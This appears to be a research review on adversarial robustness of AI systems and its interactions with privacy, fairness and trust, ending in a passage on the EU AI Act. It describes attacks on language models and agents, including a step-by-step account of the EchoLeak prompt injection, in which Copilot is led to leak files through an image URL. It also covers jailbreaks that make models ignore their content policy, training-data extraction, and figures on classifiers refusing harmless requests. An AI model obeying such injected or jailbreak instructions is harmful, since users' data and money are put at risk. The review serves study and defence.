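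Serious attempts at misuse are so rare that even a 0.38-point increase in refusals can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the classifiers catch 95% of these. Out of a million requests, they would stop about 10 dangerous ones and 3,800 harmless ones, or 400 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Developers therefore try to limit such filters to narrow subjects like biological weapons, which partly explains why other subjects are so much less protected. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that checks everything with a classifier that needs little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to one that needs more. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would reduce the ratio in this example to about 50 to one.

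Layering these defences makes an attacker's task harder. If a harmful request had a 20% chance of getting past refusal training and a 10% chance of getting past each of two classifiers, and these chances were independent, it would get past all three only 0.2% of the time. In practice the rate would probably be higher, because an unusual language or code that confuses one layer may confuse the others. AISI also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that its monitor doesn't. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that did well in their developers' own tests, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated adaptive attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

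### When a model can act

While a chatbot that fails only produces text, an AI agent that fails might send money or delete files, and the person harmed may be its own user. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need a high success rate. For example, if the attacker hides instructions on a popular web page that 10,000 agents read, and 1% of them obey, the attack has 100 victims.

Public competitions have produced most of the large-scale evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break rules on matters such as financial transactions and access to data. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. When the organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

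That competition allowed participants to address some agents directly. A later one, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, focused on instructions hidden in material such as emails, documents and code. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Of 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

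These rates describe contestants' average attempts, many of them poor, so they understate what a selected attack can do. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reports that strong attacks in one benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try had had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred tries would have been 99%, so some targets must have been much harder than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, found that attacks were succeeding less often than before, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

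Safeguards outside the model can limit the damage from an attack. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward an inbox, even if it follows an attacker's instructions. Requiring a person's approval for every payment makes it harder to steal money through the agent. Both restrictions also make the agent less useful.

In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft so far to involve an AI tool. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to a 2026 Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's tool was the only new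 element and that no other step needed AI.

If Segal is right, a more robust model might have stopped the theft at one point, but so might better checks on who was interviewing whom. Hackers can also take over a tool by stealing access to it, without manipulating the model. The case is better evidence that AI tools with valuable permissions attract serious attackers than of how easily models can be fooled.

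### Road signs and medical scans

Researchers have studied attacks on physical safety for longer, but there is less evidence from the field. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A research classifier then mislabelled the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued that the altered signs of the time did not fool detectors when viewed from many distances and angles, as they would be from a car.

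Tests on commercial cars support parts of both views. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the cars' sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than in the original research. One reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory, so an attack has to hide the sign throughout the car's approach. The tests measured whether a system recognised a sign, not whether a car crashed.

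The motive for an attack is easier to find in medical imaging. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that doctors and insurers already have financial reasons to influence diagnoses. Attackers with full knowledge of the model can make classifiers of skin, eye and chest images wrong almost every time. But an attacker who can alter a scan may not need an adversarial example. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used AI to add realistic tumours to lung scans or remove real ones, and the altered scans misled three radiologists as well as a diagnostic model. Making a classifier resistant to tiny pixel changes would not help here, because the picture itself is false, but digital signatures on scans would reveal any alteration.

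### Does greater capability bring robustness?

These weaknesses can persist even in very capable systems. Programs that play the board game Go are a good test, because they are far better than any human and learned by playing against copies of themselves that were also trained to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at a superhuman level, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It steered the game toward positions in which KataGo's stones formed a ring, and KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

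KataGo's strength in ordinary play did not protect it, because such positions had seldom come up in its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on that attack.

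Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models of many sizes on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When trained this way, they needed fewer examples to become robust, though each example took more computation. At every size tested, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. But the trends suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and developers keep training them against attacks.

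In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier that reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017, under a weaker attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes make the original object unrecognisable, so some of the remaining errors are due to the test itself.

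Among commercial language models, capability has so far been a poor predictor of robustness to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public agent competition and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A survey by the technology company TELUS Digital seems to contradict this. Models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time, far more often than large models. The two results may be compatible, since AISI compared leading models with each other and TELUS Digital included very small ones. Large models also tend to come from companies that can afford to defend them, and AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much companies invest in them.

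## Do attacks, and defences against them, expose private data?

Both attacks and defences can expose private data. Adversarial training, a defence, usually makes it easier to work out whose records a model learned from, although better training methods remove much of this effect. Attackers can also get language models to repeat text from their training data, or trick an AI assistant into sending its user's files to a stranger.

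### Telling who was in the training data

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, can reveal sensitive information by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest attack guesses that an example was in the training set (a "member") whenever the model's confidence is above some threshold, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

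Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind. In such a test, the attacker starts with odds of 1 to 1, and if δ = 0 the trained model can raise them to at most e^ε to 1. The attacker's guesses can therefore be right at most this share of the time:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73.1% for ε = 1 and 88.1% for ε = 2.

### Six defences and what they leaked

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested membership inference on networks each trained with one of six defences. Three defences were forms of adversarial training, and the other three trained the network to pass a formal check of its robustness. The table shows the best attack's accuracy on Yale Face (photographs of 38 people's faces), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

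| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial, difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Verified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Verified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

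On Yale Face, all six defences made it easier to infer whether an image had been used in training. On Fashion-MNIST, the three verified networks leaked less of this information than the ordinary network, but they had also learned less from their training images, labelling only 75% to 90% of them correctly, compared with 100% for the ordinary network.

Robust training leaks more than ordinary training because it increases the influence of individual records. It teaches the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image, so each image shapes more of the model. To test this, Song and colleagues removed 60 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, ten at a time, and retrained the networks. The robust network's confidence in the removed images changed more than the ordinary network's.

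The resistance also carries over poorly to new images. The PGD-trained network withstood attacks on 96% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. An attacker could therefore perturb an image and guess "member" if the network still labels it correctly. That rule would be right about 75% of the time, almost as often as the best attack in the table. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) infer membership in a related way, by counting the steps it takes to create an adversarial example.

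### Does better generalisation remove the leak?

If the leak comes from the gap between training images and new ones, closing that gap should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that makes a network process clean and perturbed images more similarly. On Yale Face, the attack's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, still above the 55.9% it reached against an ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell to 51.5%, below the 57.1% for an ordinary network. The penalty also made the network more robust, but lowered its accuracy on clean test images by about 4 percentage points.

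Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training on two simple clouds of points can increase or reduce overfitting, and with it the leakage of membership information. The direction depends on the size of the perturbations and the number of training examples.

These results use average accuracy, which can be a misleading measure of privacy. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. Guessing "member" whenever the network withstands an attack would flag about 96 of the 100, but also about 4,600 of the others. A flagged person would have only a 2% chance of being a member.

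*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how many training-set members an attack can identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. It used LiRA, an attack that trains many comparison models, half with a given record and half without it, and checks which half the target model resembles more.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack | Members identified, CIFAR-10 | Members identified, CIFAR-100 |
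|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 38.8% | 23.8% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial, using PGD and AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 39.9% |

With the list of 10,000 people, this attack would correctly flag about 8 training-set members for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 24 for the PGD-trained network, along with about 10 non-members in each case.

AWP adds to adversarial training by also perturbing the network's parameters, which helps the network generalise. It made the network more robust and removed most of the extra leak, so greater robustness doesn't have to mean less privacy. But all four adversarial methods that Li and colleagues tested leaked more on average than ordinary training on all three datasets, though for AWP on CIFAR-10 the difference was small enough to be chance.

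The danger may be smaller outside such tests. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA loses much of its advantage against models trained to avoid overfitting. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites evidence that membership inference barely beats guessing on large models trained on broad data. A few people can still be exposed even when an attack's average accuracy is close to 50%. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examines why some records remain vulnerable even in models that don't overfit.

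Auditors also use membership inference to check whether a developer trained on data it shouldn't have used. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), someone can alter an image so that the test wrongly identifies it as training data. A positive result is therefore weak evidence against a developer if the accuser supplied the image.

### Rebuilding faces from a model

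Membership inference can only test whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. To attack a face-recognition network, for example, the attacker adjusts the output of an AI face generator until the network recognises the face as the target person. The result is a likeness of that person, not a copy of a particular photograph.

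Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that three defences against model inversion each reduced leakage of training data roughly in proportion to how much easier they made the network to fool. The researchers then trained a network to rely on fragile features, the reverse of adversarial training. The share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the network became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

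The likely reason is that the visible features behind robust networks' clearer saliency maps also help an attacker draw a recognisable face.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that weak tests explained much of the protection offered by some newer defences that seemed to avoid the tradeoff between privacy and robustness. Changing the attack's loss function and raising its learning rate increased its success against one defence, NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. When the paper used these stronger attacks and an adversarially trained classifier to judge the reconstructed faces, robustness was a fairly good predictor of how much private data a network leaked across 13 training methods.

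The share of rebuilt faces that were recognised depended heavily on which classifier judged them. For one adversarially trained network, an ordinary classifier recognised 43% of the rebuilt faces, while an adversarially trained one recognised 90% of the same images. These attacks require full access to the network, so they are mainly a risk for released or stolen models.

Keeping several models in reserve can also leak data. A developer with many equally accurate models can switch to another when someone finds an attack on the current one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that a more varied collection makes this defence more robust, but that an attacker who sees more of the models can reconstruct the training data more accurately.

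### Does private training make a model easier to fool?

Developers usually train with differential privacy by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples, a method called DP-SGD:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so that no record has a large effect. This is "clipping".
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C.
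4. Use the noisy total to update the parameters.

Training with differential privacy protects training records, unlike the pixel noise that can certify a model's robustness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) tested its effect on two small networks that read handwritten digits. The table shows how often the Boundary Attack, an evasion attack that needs only the network's answers, fooled each network with a change of size 1 or less.

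| Training | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| Private, σ = 3, C = 10 | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Heavy noise combined with a high clipping limit made both networks much easier to fool. With the lower limit the effect was small, and when the attacker could make changes twice as large, the private custom network was harder to fool than the ordinary one (70.9% against 83.2%).

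In these experiments, the Boundary Attack succeeded 19% of the time against the ordinary custom network and 95% of the time against a private one. These rates measure robustness, not privacy, but Cresswell mistakenly cites them as showing that private training raised the success rate of membership inference.

Boenisch and colleagues also chose the 95% network to demonstrate gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker but the network is no harder to fool. PGD stopped making progress against this network, no matter how many steps it took. Another gradient-based attack needed larger changes than against the ordinary network. A developer who relied on these two attacks could have concluded that private training had made the network more robust.

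Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that the loss of robustness comes from poor settings. The clipping limit and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, don't affect the privacy guarantee but can greatly affect robustness. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the learning rates that gave the best accuracy with and without an attack. The private networks have ε = 2.

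| Training | Learning rate chosen for | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Private | Accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Private | Robustness | 89.5% | 81.0% |

Private training therefore does not have to make a model less robust, but a developer who adjusts the settings only for accuracy may produce a private model that is much easier to fool. The more robust private network is about 5 points less accurate than the robust ordinary one. The attack was PGD, so gradient masking could have inflated some of these robustness scores.

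Bu and Zhang also recommend starting from a network trained on public data. In one test, such a network kept 72% accuracy under attack after private training, 9 points more than its non-private counterpart. However, Xu and Chen (2026) proved in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that, in a small network, privacy noise can make the model learn random patterns that an attacker can exploit. They also proved that public data helps less the more it differs from the private data. A hospital with unusual scans might therefore benefit less from public data than these tests on photographs suggest.

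### Training text that language models repeat

Language models can leak whole passages of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and used membership inference to find passages it had probably memorised. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised training text, and some contained people's names and contact details.

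Safety training doesn't necessarily stop a language model from revealing its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They warned that blocking this prompt would leave the memorised text in the model, where another prompt might reach it.

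Differential privacy limits the memorisation itself. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) gives the example of VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained this way. In its 2025 technical report on the model, Google gives a guarantee of ε = 2 for each 1,024-token sequence and reports that tests found no detectable memorisation. A phone number in one sequence should hardly affect the model, but the model may still learn one that appears in many sequences. The protection also makes the model less capable, and Google compares its abilities to those of non-private models from about five years earlier.

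### When an assistant leaks its user's files

An AI assistant may also have access to private data that was never in its training set, such as its user's email. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the assistant reveal that data.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), the security research group Aim Labs described such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The attack worked as follows:

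1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't catch them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question on a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information from those files into the web address of an image in its answer.
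4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update. It said it knew of no affected customers.

Training Copilot's model with differential privacy, which protects only training records, would not have prevented this leak, because the stolen information was in files that Copilot read while answering the question. An assistant must be able to use the details in such files to answer questions about them. The leak happened because Copilot let an outsider's email control where the information went, which could happen even with a model never trained on personal data.

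## Do trust properties rise and fall together across models?

Some trust properties rise and fall together across models, but others don't, so trustworthiness isn't a single quality. In one of the largest recent comparisons of language models, fairness scores tend to rise with scores for resisting one kind of attack, while privacy scores are only weakly related to scores for most other properties. Even when two scores rise together, improving one may not improve the other, because both may depend on something else, such as how capable the model is.

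### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under adversarial prompts

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure many properties at once. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness, and on robustness to adversarial text, unfamiliar kinds of text and misleading examples in the prompt.

In the toxicity test, each model continued 1,200 harmless openings 25 times each, and failed on an opening if any continuation was toxic. With ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 failed on 1.2% of openings and GPT-4 on 0.3%, compared with 31% for the largest version of the older GPT-3. When instructed to ignore their content policy and be rude, GPT-3.5 failed on 99% and GPT-4 on 100%.

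Bias and privacy followed a similar pattern. Under ordinary instructions, neither model agreed with most stereotypes, but instructions to be biased could lead both to agree. Both protected some personal details from earlier in a conversation, such as Social Security numbers, but revealed every kind once the prompt included examples of leaks.

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but adversarial instructions misled it more easily, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. Some of the attacks changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which ordinary users can't normally edit. Both models are also long out of date.

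The same kind of prompt could therefore damage several properties of one model at once. Most later comparisons test each property separately, so they can show whether models that do well on one property also do well on others, but not whether a model's fairness or privacy holds up under attack.

### Correlations across 121 models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of nine properties on 121 language models. The table shows some of the correlations between scores, where 1 means two scores rise in step and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

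| Properties compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting altered text / coping with unfamiliar writing styles | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Privacy / avoiding harmful answers | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Answering harmless requests / avoiding harmful answers | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Answering harmless requests / resisting jailbreaks | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

Models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. Privacy had an average correlation of 0.13 with the other eight properties, ignoring sign, and six of the eight correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. For example, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and 48.4 for privacy, while GPT-4o scored 51.4 and 91.1.

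Deniz and colleagues list full scores for 42 models. Calculated from those scores, the correlation between fairness and resistance to altered text is about 0.66 across the 35 models that aren't distilled from others. Without the nine smallest models it is about 0.45, so part of the link comes from small models doing badly at both. Adding the seven distilled models to the original 35 lowers it to about 0.42. A correlation like this depends heavily on which models the researchers include.

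Some comparisons between model generations are also less informative than they look. Deniz and colleagues report that privacy scores fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but they tested GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

### Is there one underlying safety ability?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one number per model could predict most of its safety scores, as it should if trustworthiness were a single quality. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain many scores. Across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models.

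Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. The labels are approximate, since the truthfulness factor includes a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The eight benchmarks don't cover privacy or group fairness.

Tests with the same label may not measure the same thing either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is one of the four tests behind the fairness scores in *aiXamine*.

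### When a robustness test measures capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 benchmarks, then correlated these scores with the models' safety scores. For images, they used 63 adversarially trained classifiers and measured capability by ordinary accuracy.

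| Test of robustness | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: questions written to fool older language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: text altered to fool older language models | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++: text altered with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found using gradients (GCG) | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A: naturally difficult photographs | 0.98 |
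| PGD attacks on photographs | −0.42 |

The first three tests use fixed inputs that researchers designed to fool earlier models, so a newer model can pass by being better at the task without being harder to attack. Scores on the unaltered versions of AdvGLUE's questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost the same as the correlation for the altered versions.

The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak. With only 26 models, chance would produce a correlation outside ±0.39 about one time in 20, and only TAP's correlation is outside that range. But the results are evidence against a strong positive link between capability and jailbreak resistance, as is AISI's later comparison of leading models.

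*aiXamine* bases its score for resisting altered text entirely on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, so the link between that score and fairness may be weak evidence about resistance to a real attacker. Capability could raise both the robustness and fairness scores, since Ren and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer. Its correlation with scores on the ambiguous questions, which test bias more directly, was −0.37.

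### Why a correlation doesn't show what a remedy would do

Suppose capability raises both robustness and fairness scores. The two will be correlated even if neither affects the other, and a developer who improves robustness without changing capability will leave fairness where it was. Researchers can estimate how much correlation remains among equally capable models with a partial correlation. If R is robustness, F is fairness and C is capability, it is

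(r_RF − r_RC · r_FC) / √((1 − r_RC²)(1 − r_FC²))

where r_RF is the ordinary correlation between robustness and fairness, and so on. If r_RF is 0.66 and both scores have an invented correlation of 0.7 with capability, the partial correlation is only 0.33. Even that could come from causes nobody measured, such as how much a company spends on testing.

A correlation near zero can also be misleading. For example, adversarial training might make models leak more private data, but the companies that use it might also be the ones that remove personal details from their training data. The two effects could cancel out across models, but a developer who adopted only the adversarial training would still end up with a model that leaks more.

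Models from one developer are also not independent evidence. In *aiXamine*, the five largest Qwen3.5 models all score between 98 and 100 for resisting jailbreaks and between 48 and 55 for privacy. These similar scores probably reflect one set of training decisions. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families of models when they calculate their margins of error. Small samples are also unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks for AI agents disappeared when the comparison grew to 18 models.

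### Changing one model at a time

Comparing versions of the same model removes many of these differences. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Property | Original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Coping with unfamiliar writing styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 96.6 | 73.4 |
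| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Fairness | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| Privacy | 78.6 | 73.5 |

Every score fell, but fairness and privacy fell far less than robustness. Deniz and colleagues think that training only on the teacher's answers made the model brittle. But the writing-style test asks whether a text is positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 10% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, rather than being fooled into giving a wrong one.

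Pruning removes some of a model's parameters so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports scores for five pruned versions of Gemma 1.1 7B. Two of them had almost the same robustness to varied inputs, 64.4% and 63.6%, but their fairness scores were 29.8% and 54.5%. The original model scored 68.9% for robustness and 44.7% for fairness, so pruning could lower robustness while raising fairness.

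Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, compared four types of model on eight datasets, including mortgage applications and medical records. No type did well on everything. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate on seven datasets and among the hardest to fool, but its explanations were often among the least faithful. Logistic regression usually had the most faithful explanations but was easier to fool. (*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) likewise found no language model that excelled on all eight properties it tested for use in mental health.)

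Singh and colleagues then reweighted the training data to make the same types of model fairer. Adversarial robustness tended to fall, sometimes sharply, though it rose in a few cases. They estimated robustness from only 20 records per run, so the individual results are noisy. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that training language models on human preferences often made trust properties worse.

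### Cresswell's twenty harmful interactions

Cresswell reviews evidence on fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty, and for each of the ten pairs gives at least one way that improving each property can harm the other. For example, differentially private training clips large gradients. Records from small or difficult groups tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most and makes the model less accurate for those groups.

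The review considers only about one technical method per property. Cresswell argues that harm must be common if it turns up in all 20 directions despite this restriction. The review deliberately leaves out helpful interactions because it is meant to warn developers about risks.

How much can one example per direction establish? Suppose researchers had run 30 independent experiments on each of the 20 directions, and each had a 20% chance of finding harm. Someone looking for one harmful result in every direction would succeed with probability

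(1 − 0.8^30)^20 ≈ 98%

So Cresswell could have filled all 20 places even if four in five experiments had found no harm. If the chance of harm had been only 1%, filling them all would have been almost impossible. The review is therefore good evidence that harmful interactions aren't very rare, but it doesn't show that they are the usual result or how large they are.

Some of the 20 entries also don't show one property damaging another. One is that an attacker can manipulate an explanation, but that doesn't mean that providing the explanation made the model's answers easier to change. Another is that a set of possible labels is harder to explain than a single label, which is a difficulty rather than a measured loss.

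Improving one property can also improve another. Tocchetti and colleagues describe research in which certified robustness methods improved fairness, and combining them with methods for reducing bias improved both robustness and fairness. The six defences that Cresswell cites for leaking training data did not always leak more than ordinary training.

Cresswell accepts that a small harm may be worth the benefit and recommends that developers measure every relevant property whenever they change a model to improve one. That advice is sound even if most interactions are harmless, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will matter.

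### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether making a model robust improves its other properties, researchers would have to change its robustness and keep everything else as similar as possible:

1. Train many copies of one model on the same data, assigning each at random to ordinary training or to one of several strengths of adversarial training.
2. Measure fairness, privacy, explanations, calibration and safety on ordinary inputs.
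3. Attack each of these properties directly, using adaptive attacks.
4. Repeat everything with other models, datasets and methods of making a model robust.

The last step matters because adversarial training also affects accuracy and how much the model memorises. If fairness improved under adversarial training but not under another method that made the model equally robust, robustness was probably not the cause. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain many side effects of defences, so researchers should measure those too.

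Each property also needs more than one test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 models on five benchmarks of harmful behaviour and found that the rankings of fine-tuned models changed substantially depending on how researchers tested them.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Song and colleagues measured how defences changed privacy, and Rivas and Frank measured how adversarial training changed fairness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of 326 image classifiers, compares training methods only on matching sets of models, which is better controlled than comparing whatever models are available. *Amulet* (2025) provides software for testing how a defence against one risk affects others, but notes that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated how factors such as model size and dataset size influence these effects.

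## What do laws and standards require of robustness?

The EU's AI Act and the main US guidance mostly treat robustness as one of several separate goals. Both ask developers to protect AI systems against attack, look for bias and make outputs understandable, but neither expressly requires them to check that a system stays fair or explainable during an attack. One new EU ban comes closer, because a system's legality can depend on how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them.

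### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and medical devices. A system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15 before putting it on the market.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address data poisoning, "model poisoning" (manipulation of pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", which the Act doesn't define.

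Because of the words "where appropriate", a provider has to address only the attacks that matter for its system.

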